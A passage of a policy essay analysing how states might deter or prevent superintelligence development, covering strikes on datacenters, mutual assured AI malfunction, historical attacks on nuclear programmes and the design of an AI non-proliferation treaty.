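The strikes seriously impaired two of the three groups of datacenters that back one another up in Amazon's Emirati region. Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments, and services were still disrupted on 11 March. According to SMEX, later Iranian attacks further damaged Amazon's sites in Bahrain. SMEX also cites unconfirmed civil society reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two datacenters in Tehran.

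An attack on an illegal training run could have similar effects if the building also served banks or hospitals. The operator of a secret project might put such services there deliberately to deter an attack.

### False alarms, pretexts and nuclear retaliation

Even with good intelligence, analysts could flag mostly innocent sites, because illegal ones would be rare. Suppose that 1,000 buildings look suspicious and two contain illegal clusters. If analysts flag 95 per cent of illegal sites and 1 per cent of innocent ones, they will flag about two illegal sites and ten innocent ones. An inspection could usually tell them apart, but a state outside the treaty can refuse inspection, perhaps to protect an unrelated military secret. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

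As safeguards against a mistaken attack, the proposal relies on requiring credible evidence, trying other measures first and having the council review the attack. The review happens afterwards, so the council could punish a mistake but could not prevent it. A better rule might require independent experts to confirm the evidence before any military strike, at least when a training run had weeks left.

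A strike could also kill civilians. Yudkowsky would first have diplomats warn the government concerned that it must shut the datacenter down or lose it. He wants the government to understand the threat and be able to avoid it, and the warning would also give staff time to leave. But the operator could use that time to copy the partly trained model to another site. A cyberattack would put fewer people at risk, and the law might require it instead of a strike if it could achieve the same result.

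A government might also exaggerate the danger from a datacenter as a pretext for attacking a rival. Article XII forbids Parties to use Protective Actions for conquest, regime change or the seizure of resources. The attacker must publicly state its targets, its purpose and when it will stop. Other Parties can complain about misuse, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Under the companion treaty, a 15-member council would decide by majority, so no single government could block a finding.

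Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties often leave the possibility of force implicit. They want to state it explicitly because they think this strengthens deterrence and allows rules against abuse. Governments already attack weapons programmes without such a clause, and published conditions would give other countries a standard for judging such attacks. But the clause would also give an aggressor a justification, and some governments might refuse to sign a treaty that allowed others to bomb them.

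The most dangerous case is a violator with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which he says may have about 50 of them. If it built an unmonitored datacenter with stolen chips and ignored diplomacy, he thinks other countries should destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk.

He wants governments to announce this policy clearly in advance, because countries have ended up at war by misunderstanding what others would fight over. He cites a view that Hitler misread Britain's polite warnings before invading Poland, and a similar account of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. A clear threat could reduce such misunderstandings. It would also make it harder for the threatening government to back down. If the strike would be unlawful, the International Court of Justice's reasoning in its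 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons implies that threatening it would be unlawful too.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how likely the particular run is to cause a catastrophe. Let p be the chance that the run would lead to human extinction if nobody stopped it, and q the chance that a strike would start a nuclear war. If such a war killed a tenth as many people as extinction would, and the strike was certain to stop the run, it would save lives on average only if:

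p > q ÷ 10

Suppose a run has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a superintelligence, which would then have a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. The run's chance of causing extinction, p, would be one in 10,000, so the strike would be worthwhile only if its chance of starting a nuclear war were below one in 1,000. Someone who thought superintelligence was certain to kill everyone would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to one in 100.

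These numbers are illustrative. The formula also leaves out future generations and the possibility that one unpunished violation would encourage others, either of which would strengthen the case for a strike. But the chance that a run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a superintelligence is probably far below one in 1,000, since developers had already trained dozens of models of that size by 2025. Attacking a nuclear power over such a run would be reckless, even for someone who shared Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence.

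## Whether threats of sabotage or attack would deter

If a government has to strike an illegal datacenter, its threats have already failed. It would much rather never have to carry them out, especially against a nuclear power.

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it cost more than it is worth. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the act fail, for example by destroying a datacenter before a training run ends. Deterrence by punishment threatens some further harm, such as sanctions or attacks on other targets. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), says the threatened harm must outweigh the expected gain, and the other side's leaders must care about such costs. Deterrence also has five practical requirements:

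- a clearly defined forbidden act;
- detection early enough to respond;
- the ability to stop the project;
- a threat that the other side believes;
- safety for those who comply, since a state that expects an attack anyway has little reason to hold back.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan of this kind comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (an entrepreneur). They predict that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. Knowing this, no state would openly try for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction,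 in which neither nuclear superpower attacks because the other could still retaliate.

A state would start with covert sabotage of its rival's project. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on datacenters, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually would give the rival chances to back down. The plan also includes talks about what would provoke an attack, and datacenters in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

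Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state attacks first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this matters. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds:

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is a fixed cost. With D at 100 and I at 1, the prize must be worth 102 if the strike has an even chance of success, and 910 if the chance is one in ten. States keep π low by protecting their weapons, for instance by putting them on submarines. The paper argues that a race to build human-level AI has no such safeguard, because the winner would be too dominant for the loser to retaliate.

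Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since states would act before anyone won. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, questions whether winning would be so decisive, because a country that was behind could probably protect its nuclear forces from AI-enabled attacks, and China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one.

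MAIM also differs from a treaty like the MIRI draft, which has a published limit and a council. Under MAIM, ordinary AI development continues, and each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. The simplest version of MAIM requires no agreement, but Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a path to one, because fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections.

The two approaches are more similar than they appear when applied to the United States and China. Both countries have vetoes under the MIRI draft, so each would ultimately rely on its own threats to make the other comply.

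### Whether datacenters meet the requirements

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives "intelligence recursion", AI research and development done entirely by AI, as an example of what states should deter. Abecassis objects that companies automate research gradually, so a state could approach this line in small steps without clearly crossing it. Once it did cross, its rivals might have almost no time to react. Models that are better at programming also tend to be better at AI research, even if nobody intended them to be.

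Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. But everyone would recognise an attack on the grid as hostile, whereas AI companies automate research to make better products and may not realise that a foreign government sees this as a threat.

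A limit on chips or training computation is much clearer. Abecassis recommends drawing the line earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power, although this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), identifies four difficulties in detecting a rival's AI progress. Chips and datacenters are imperfect measures of progress, because better algorithms also matter. A breakthrough might happen faster than intelligence agencies could recognise it. Development is spread over many laboratories and sites. And the spying needed to monitor a rival would also help a country steal its technology, which could increase tensions.

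Arnold's example of a missed breakthrough is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A false alarm could be just as dangerous, since the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are probably right that the danger comes from the race, but that does not make threats any more effective against a project that nobody has detected.

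Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. Developers closely monitor training and can return to an earlier saved version of a model if something goes wrong. The American and Chinese teams in the tabletop exercises he describes often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress without stopping it. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he had earlier with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, consider AI projects very vulnerable, because their datacenters are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months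 or years.

How many targets an attacker must hit depends on what it wants to prevent. Disabling a few of the largest datacenters might stop a training run beyond today's frontier. But much smaller clusters can break the MIRI draft's limit, so an attacker trying to enforce that limit against a large, uncooperative country would have to destroy nearly all of that country's AI chips.

Better security at AI projects could also make threats against them more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race, but warns that if AI projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles.

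Threats of sabotage or attack may not be believable, because leaders may not consider superintelligence real enough to risk a war over. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that, without concrete evidence, leaders are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. A threat to attack datacenters would be credible against many countries, but the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons.

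In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tries to quantify these doubts for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would use attacks to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

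These probabilities are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 51 per cent if each were 80 per cent, and 12.5 per cent if each were 50 per cent. Delaney's second step also requires actual attacks, so the figure excludes the best outcome for deterrence, in which the threat alone makes the United States hold back.

**Safety for those who comply.** Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searches the other's AI work for signs of danger and is ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. A government that had held back could still be attacked by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja want talks and verification to reduce this risk. Inspectors could verify a limit on chips more easily than a ban on automating research, which is another advantage of basing the limit on hardware.

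### Vulnerable or resilient datacenters

MAIM works only if datacenters remain vulnerable, and its proposers advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence, keep investing in AI, and make their infrastructure harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring AI-related conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

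Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single breakthrough would let one country dominate. If he is right, states would have much less reason to attack. But gradual progress would not by itself prevent the loss of control that a moratorium's proponents fear most.

Some of Mazarr's measures would also make a moratorium harder to enforce. He suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, but a chip register depends on governments declaring where their chips are. Protecting a declared datacenter from attack would hinder inspectors less than hiding it.

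### The choice between two states

A small model can show how these considerations interact. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) studies two states that each decide whether to race or pause, and calculates when each choice serves their interests. The following example is much simpler, and its numbers are invented:

- If both states hold back, each scores 0.
- If one state races alone and succeeds, it gains 10 and the other loses 20.
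- The other state has a 60 per cent chance of detecting the project in time. It then always attacks and stops the project, at no cost to itself.
- A state whose project is stopped loses 10, including the project itself and any further retaliation.
- If both race, neither can stop the other, and each has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 20.

Each cell below gives state A's average result, then state B's.

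| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −8, −2 |
| **A races** | −2, −8 | −5, −5 |

If A expects B to hold back, A should hold back too, because 0 is better than −2. If A expects B to race, A should also race, because −5 is better than −8. The threat can therefore keep a pause going once both states trust it, but it cannot end a race that has already begun. Both states would have to change course together to do that, which is a good reason to want an agreement as well as threats.

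The result also depends on the chance of detection, d, the gain from success, G, and the loss from being caught, C. On average, a state that races alone receives:

(1 − d) × G − d × C

Racing alone is worthwhile when d is less than G ÷ (G + C). *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) derives a threshold of the same form for a state considering an attack on a coalition, and notes that nuclear weapons greatly increase the harm from retaliation. The next table keeps G at 10.

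| Loss if caught | Result with 20% detection | With 60% | With 90% | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7.6 | +2.8 | −0.8 | Over 83% |
| 10 | +6 | −2 | −8 | Over 50% |
| 30 | +2 | −14 | −26 | Over 25% |

Harsher retaliation can compensate for poor detection, but it is harder to threaten convincingly. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of success, which gives the other state an expected loss of 2 if it does nothing. If an attack carries a 1 per cent risk of a nuclear war valued at −1,000, attacking has an expected loss of 10. A rational government would not attack, and its rival would know that.

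Mistaken attacks also weaken deterrence. If a state that held back had a 20 per cent chance of being attacked anyway, and lost 10 when that happened, holding back would be worth −2 on average. In the original example, racing against a state that holds back is also worth −2, so the threat would no longer give either state a reason to comply.

A deeper objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Rehman and his RAND colleagues, is that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it destroyed. In the model, a state that held back would then lose 10 for certain, while one that raced would lose 10 only if caught, so racing would be better unless detection was certain. A threat merely to destroy the project could not deter a state that saw the choice this way.

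Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a state that raced would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and doing so would reveal its intentions. The objection is also weaker if a state that holds back can keep using existing AI, as the MIRI draft allows. Governments could weaken it further by rewarding compliance or threatening punishment beyond the loss of the project.

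### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but they give no figures for what that action achieved. The results of attacks on nuclear programmes have varied widely.

In 1981, Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor before it began operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it. Whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb is disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. Another political scientist, Dan Reiter, reports that the nuclear workforce grew from about 400 to 7,000. Iraq switched to enriching uranium at sites hidden from inspectors, and came much closer to a weapon before the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed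 ended the work.

In 2007, Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor. No public evidence shows that Syria built a replacement before its government fell in December 2024, which implies a delay of at least 17 years. The civil war that began in 2011 may account for some of that delay. Syria cleared the site and restricted inspections, so outsiders cannot rule out hidden work, but nothing indicates that the programme continued.

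The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009–2010. Abecassis says it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated a delay of 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted this, because Iran replaced the machines and its total output of enriched uranium continued to grow. Before the attack, Iran had already put the main centrifuge halls at Natanz underground and begun building a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow, so Stuxnet did not cause either decision.

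In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz and Fordow. A leaked preliminary assessment by American military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Neither estimate established what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors could no longer verify. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and satellite images showed continued construction at another deeply buried site near Natanz, where work had begun before the bombing. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, so nobody can now check the estimates against how long Iran would have taken to recover from the June strikes alone.

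The attack on Syria, which hit a single reactor that the country could not easily replace, appears to have caused the longest delay. Iran could recover from damage because it had several sites, trained engineers and its own centrifuge industry. The cases also show that one attack does not reliably deter the next project. After bombing Osirak, Israel announced that it would not let its enemies develop weapons of mass destruction, yet Syria built a reactor and Iran expanded its enrichment programme. But a list of attacks leaves out any government that quietly gave up because it feared one, so it cannot show how often deterrence succeeds.

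### Where the comparison with chips fails

Bombing the datacenter that trained a model would not destroy copies stored elsewhere, and a developer can make those copies in minutes and keep them in different countries. Nuclear weapons differ in this respect because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a country has to produce slowly and cannot copy.

A damaged AI programme would also recover more easily with time than a damaged nuclear one, because the computation needed for a given AI ability has been falling far faster than the effort needed to enrich uranium. Suppose an attack destroyed 90 per cent of a country's AI chips. If the computation needed continued to fall threefold each year, then after about 2.1 years the remaining 10 per cent could do what all the chips could do before the attack, even if the country never obtained another chip.

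Chips are in other ways easier to control than centrifuges. Iran makes its own centrifuges, but almost every country depends on foreign companies for advanced AI chips. Combining an attack with an embargo could therefore delay most AI programmes for longer than an attack alone. This combination would be less effective against China, which makes some of its own chips.

Large datacenters would also be harder to move underground than centrifuges, since they need much more electricity and cooling. But a cluster just large enough to break the MIRI limit would be far easier to hide than one large enough to train another GPT-6 Astra.

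The political difference is at least as important. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries attacked them, whereas the United States and China could each respond to an attack on their datacenters with nuclear strikes that destroy the attacker's cities.

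## Writing a non-proliferation treaty for advanced AI

Neither the United States nor China can safely force the other to stop training more capable AI, so a lasting restriction on both would need an agreement. Most drafters start from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Scher and colleagues model their preamble on it, and Miotti lists it first among the treaties whose principles he borrows.

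### Two meanings of non-proliferation

Non-proliferation usually means keeping a technology from states that lack it, while states that already have it may keep it. It can also mean banning the technology for everyone, including the states best placed to build it. American controls on chip sales to China are non-proliferation in the first sense. A moratorium on superintelligence requires the second, because its supporters believe superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it.

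Some proposals fall in between. Under "Chips for Peace", a plan published by Lawfare, the United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed a conditional treaty in TIME in 2024. Its members would halt potentially unsafe training once government AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control.

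| Proposal | What the leading states give up | When |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Sales to restricted countries | Now |
| Chips for Peace | Freedom from regulation at home | On joining |
| Barten's conditional treaty | Potentially unsafe training | When loss of control seems near |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP | On joining |
| Miotti | Training and using models above 10²⁴ FLOP | On joining |
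| MIRI draft | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP, some research and unmonitored datacenters | On joining |

A universal ban has some support among people who have held office in nuclear-armed states. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British Defence Secretary who once saw nuclear war as the gravest threat to humanity calls for a ban on superintelligence.

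Even a universal ban can leave states unequal. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, so American companies would still have GPT-6 Astra, while everyone would be limited to far less computation for training new models. The NPT has a similar cut-off, which has caused resentment for more than half a century.

### The nuclear bargain and its record

The NPT took effect in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV gives them access to civil nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

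The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined. The total includes North Korea, because the members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving, then suspended the decision one day before the three months' notice ran out. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, claiming that it had only one day of notice left to serve, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

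President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Scher and colleagues observe that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number down, but nobody can say how much it deserves. American security guarantees also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build weapons. The treaty did help some states to disarm. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined after agreeing to give up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

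Many members complain that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but none of the five has set a date for giving up its own. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. India has always rejected the NPT as discriminatory.

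China benefits from the nuclear cut-off, but a similar cut-off for AI would leave it behind the United States. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, but Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead as a drawback of their plan. Both could be right at different times, since the United States would start with better models but could not use its extra chips to build new ones. Drafters could reduce the initial gap by giving every member access to the best approved models.

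### The forbidden act and duties at home

Miotti's treaty would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Dozens of existing models exceed that limit, so the ban on possession and use would force governments to shut down popular services and outlaw files that people already have on their computers. The MIRI draft avoids this by restricting new training.

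Both drafts also ban superintelligence by name. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so enforcement would rely mostly on the limit on computation. Miotti also bans human-level AI, which he defines as AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Governments could easily disagree about whether a product already on sale meets that definition.

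A 1995 protocol is a precedent for banning a weapon before armies adopt it. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. But Scher and colleagues point out that it does not try to stop everyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. The first article of their proposed treaty goes further and forbids any activity that "materially" advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

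Barten's conditional treaty would be easier to sign because members could keep training until the danger seemed close. But it would depend on the safety institutes recognising the danger in time, which supporters of fixed caps doubt anyone can do. Members would also need a chip register and trained inspectors by then, so they would have to pay for much of the enforcement system long before they used it.

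The drafts rely to different degrees on governments policing themselves. *A Narrow Path* has national regulators license large training runs. This could work where regulators can enforce rules against the wishes of government and business. In China, regulators, local officials and the leaders of state-backed companies all answer to the same party, and a regulator under pressure might begin by overlooking one under-reported run. Miotti has states report their own hardware, though he also wants them to negotiate rules for independent investigators. He would require states to rehearse emergency plans, such as halting a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model. The MIRI draft assumes that governments will not trust one another's regulators and requires foreign inspectors from the start.

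### Inducements and states that stay out

Only about 30 countries operate nuclear power plants, so the NPT's offer of civil technology has probably mattered less to most members than the assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. Access to AI could be a stronger incentive, since almost every economy can use it. Access is also easier to withdraw, because a member can let another country use a model over the internet without handing over the chips or weights, and can cut off the service later. Nuclear suppliers had much less control over what they sold. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada.

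Miotti proposes that the benefits of safe AI be "distributed globally", but this gives a state no reason to join, because outsiders would share the benefits too. The MIRI draft lets non-Parties rent computing power but not own AI chips. Renting would have to be less attractive than joining, or states could get most of the benefits without accepting inspectors.

Suppliers also have to resist making exceptions for important customers. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports, agreed to allow civil nuclear trade with India even though India had never joined the NPT. If a large country stayed outside an AI treaty, chipmakers would probably lobby for a similar exemption so they could sell to it.

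A treaty can govern how its members act towards states outside it, though it cannot bind those states. Miotti's text has no clause on this. Article I of the MIRI draft requires Parties to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to stop the development of superintelligence in non-Parties. According to MIRI, this does not oblige Parties to enforce the ban on non-Parties. A small member could therefore stay out of a confrontation as long as it did not impede such measures.

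*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any country that understood the threat would want to sign, and that even North Korea has refrained from using its nuclear weapons. This assumes that governments will come to share the proposers' view of the risk. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, and expected lasting military superiority if all went well, could understand the argument and still refuse to sign.

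### Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations and is claimed by China as its own territory. Miotti's treaty is open to "all States", and ratifications go to the UN Secretary-General as depositary, so Taiwan would be very unlikely to be able to join. Under the MIRI draft, Taiwan could not own AI chips or the means of making them if it could not become a Party. Read literally, this would halt the production that the draft is meant to allow under supervision.

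Earlier agreements suggest two ways an AI treaty could cover Taiwan. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970, a year before the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing, and the IAEA still inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement that also involves the United States. In 2002 Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", which did not require anyone to recognise it as a state. An AI treaty could similarly cover Taiwan's chip factories through a side agreement or admit Taiwan as a chip-producing territory.

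Neither solution settles who would inspect TSMC. China might insist on sending its own officials, and Taiwan would fear that they would pass manufacturing secrets to a government that threatens to invade. Inspectors from third countries would be more acceptable to Taiwan, but the United States and China both want to verify compliance for themselves. Some Taiwanese also believe that the world's dependence on their chips discourages an invasion, so they would be reluctant to accept a treaty that cut chip production.

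### Changing the treaty and leaving it

If algorithms keep improving, members of an AI treaty will have to lower its computing limits quickly. The NPT would be a poor model for this. Amending it takes the approval of a majority of its members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board. Even then, the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Members have never amended the NPT.

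Scher and colleagues note that the NPT leaves the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA, and suggest that a real AI agreement might leave out many of their numbers. Their technical body could also add detail to the list of dangerous activities without a new treaty. Miotti proposes yearly reviews and would also let an international agency adjust the thresholds. Faster procedures give legislatures less control. If a parliament ratified a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit on its companies could drop to 10²³ a year later without a vote in that parliament.

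An NPT member may leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Miotti adopts this wording but extends the notice to six months. During that time, a state could bring its chips together and collect data, then start training the day the notice expired. With 100,000 H100s, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP 117 days later. The other members would have about ten months to change its mind or stop it, provided it waited for the notice to run out.

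Under Article I of the MIRI draft, a state that left would become a non-Party and lose its right to own AI chips. This would remove much of the benefit of joining, stockpiling chips and then leaving. It could also discourage governments from joining, since they would have to place their most valuable computers under the treaty and could not take them back by leaving. The rule would be hardest to enforce against the United States or China, which own most of the chips.

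These clauses would change a great deal in negotiation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the MIRI text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was written by people who say they are not policymakers and not well-versed in international law.

### Borrowing from chemical weapons and the ozone layer

Other treaties may be better models than the NPT for a ban that applies to everyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security agreements, including those on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the chemical weapons inspectorate from 2010 to 2018, argue that governments have managed global risks before and must now do the same for AI.

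The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 exempts no member from its ban. The United States and Russia had to destroy their declared stockpiles, and the United States finished in 2023. Miotti's ban on development, transfer, possession and use closely resembles the convention's. The MIRI draft takes its procedure for questioning a suspected violator from the convention. Its rules on chip sales to non-Parties also parallel the convention's rules on chemical sales, which bar members from selling the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-members and require a certificate of intended use before they sell some of the others.

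The convention's definition of a weapon is harder to apply to AI. A toxic chemical is legal if its type and quantity fit a peaceful purpose, so an inspector can compare a factory's purchases with its output of plastics or pesticides. A general-purpose AI model has no single purpose to check against, which is one reason the drafts measure computation. Governments also found chemical weapons relatively easy to give up, because protective equipment had made them less useful against modern armies. By contrast, they would be giving up frontier AI while companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it.

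In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty proposal, Scher adds the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a precedent. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer, and every UN member has joined. Four of its rules would help with the problems above:

- Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with outsiders.
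- Developing countries had ten extra years to comply with the original limits.
- Richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes.
- A two-thirds vote can tighten the limit on a listed chemical for every member, without new ratifications.

The voting rule is especially relevant to a computing limit that has to fall over time. It also requires a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed countries, so neither group can impose a lower limit on the other.

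The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. Inference-only chips might give chipmakers something similar to sell, but a company that wants a more capable model has no substitute for training one. Violations of the protocol were also easier to detect than secret training runs would be, and their damage was easier to repair. In 2018 scientists reported, using data from air monitoring stations, that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Others later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Production then fell, and the damage to the ozone layer was small. Air monitoring can't detect a secret training run, which could be over within days.

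Scher himself tells his audience that governments have done similar things before, but that they should not think of the proposal as "super normal".

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The NPT's ban on transferring weapons works because a warhead is a physical object that its owner has good reason to guard. Model weights are so easy to copy that a ban on transferring them might come too late. An AI treaty therefore has to stop developers from making dangerous models at all. The NPT controls both nuclear material and weapons, but for AI, controlling chips matters more than controlling finished models.

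The same AI chips can be used to answer customers' questions and train a prohibited model on the same day, without any physical change. Nuclear centrifuges can also serve both civil and military purposes, because they can enrich uranium for a power plant or for a bomb. But power plants usually need uranium enriched to 3–5 per cent and bombs about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference.

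AI also differs from nuclear technology in scale, with more than 20 million AI chips in the world and a little over 400 nuclear power reactors. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* points out that governments tightly controlled nuclear technology from the beginning, while people already use AI every day. It recommends aviation as a model instead, because common rules have kept flying safe while the industry grew. But aviation rules were designed for an industry that everyone wants to continue and in which investigators can learn from crashes. They are a better guide to regulating ordinary AI than to preventing the creation of a system that might leave no chance to try again after a failure.

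In July 2026, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, published a broader objection. It argued that AI should not be treated as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the industrial inputs to it. This is a good argument against counting models, but it is much weaker against the treaties discussed here, because AI chips are among those inputs and inspectors can count them.

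India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built their first nuclear explosives after the NPT took effect. The treaty survived because four more nuclear-armed states did not end the world. An AI treaty with the same record would have failed if any one of them could have built an uncontrollable superintelligence. Suppose 20 countries could build one, and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of secretly doing so in any year. The chance that at least one would succeed within ten years would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent.

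This comparison makes AI treaties look worse than they are in one respect. Most violations of a low limit would fall far short of superintelligence, so the other members would have some time to respond. The NPT has a similar margin, because inspectors try to detect diverted nuclear material before a state can turn it into a bomb.

### Whether the leading states would keep such a treaty

Law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that the United States and China could both have good reasons to comply. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Their second essay, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintains that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways they can verify, report and have independently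 audited.

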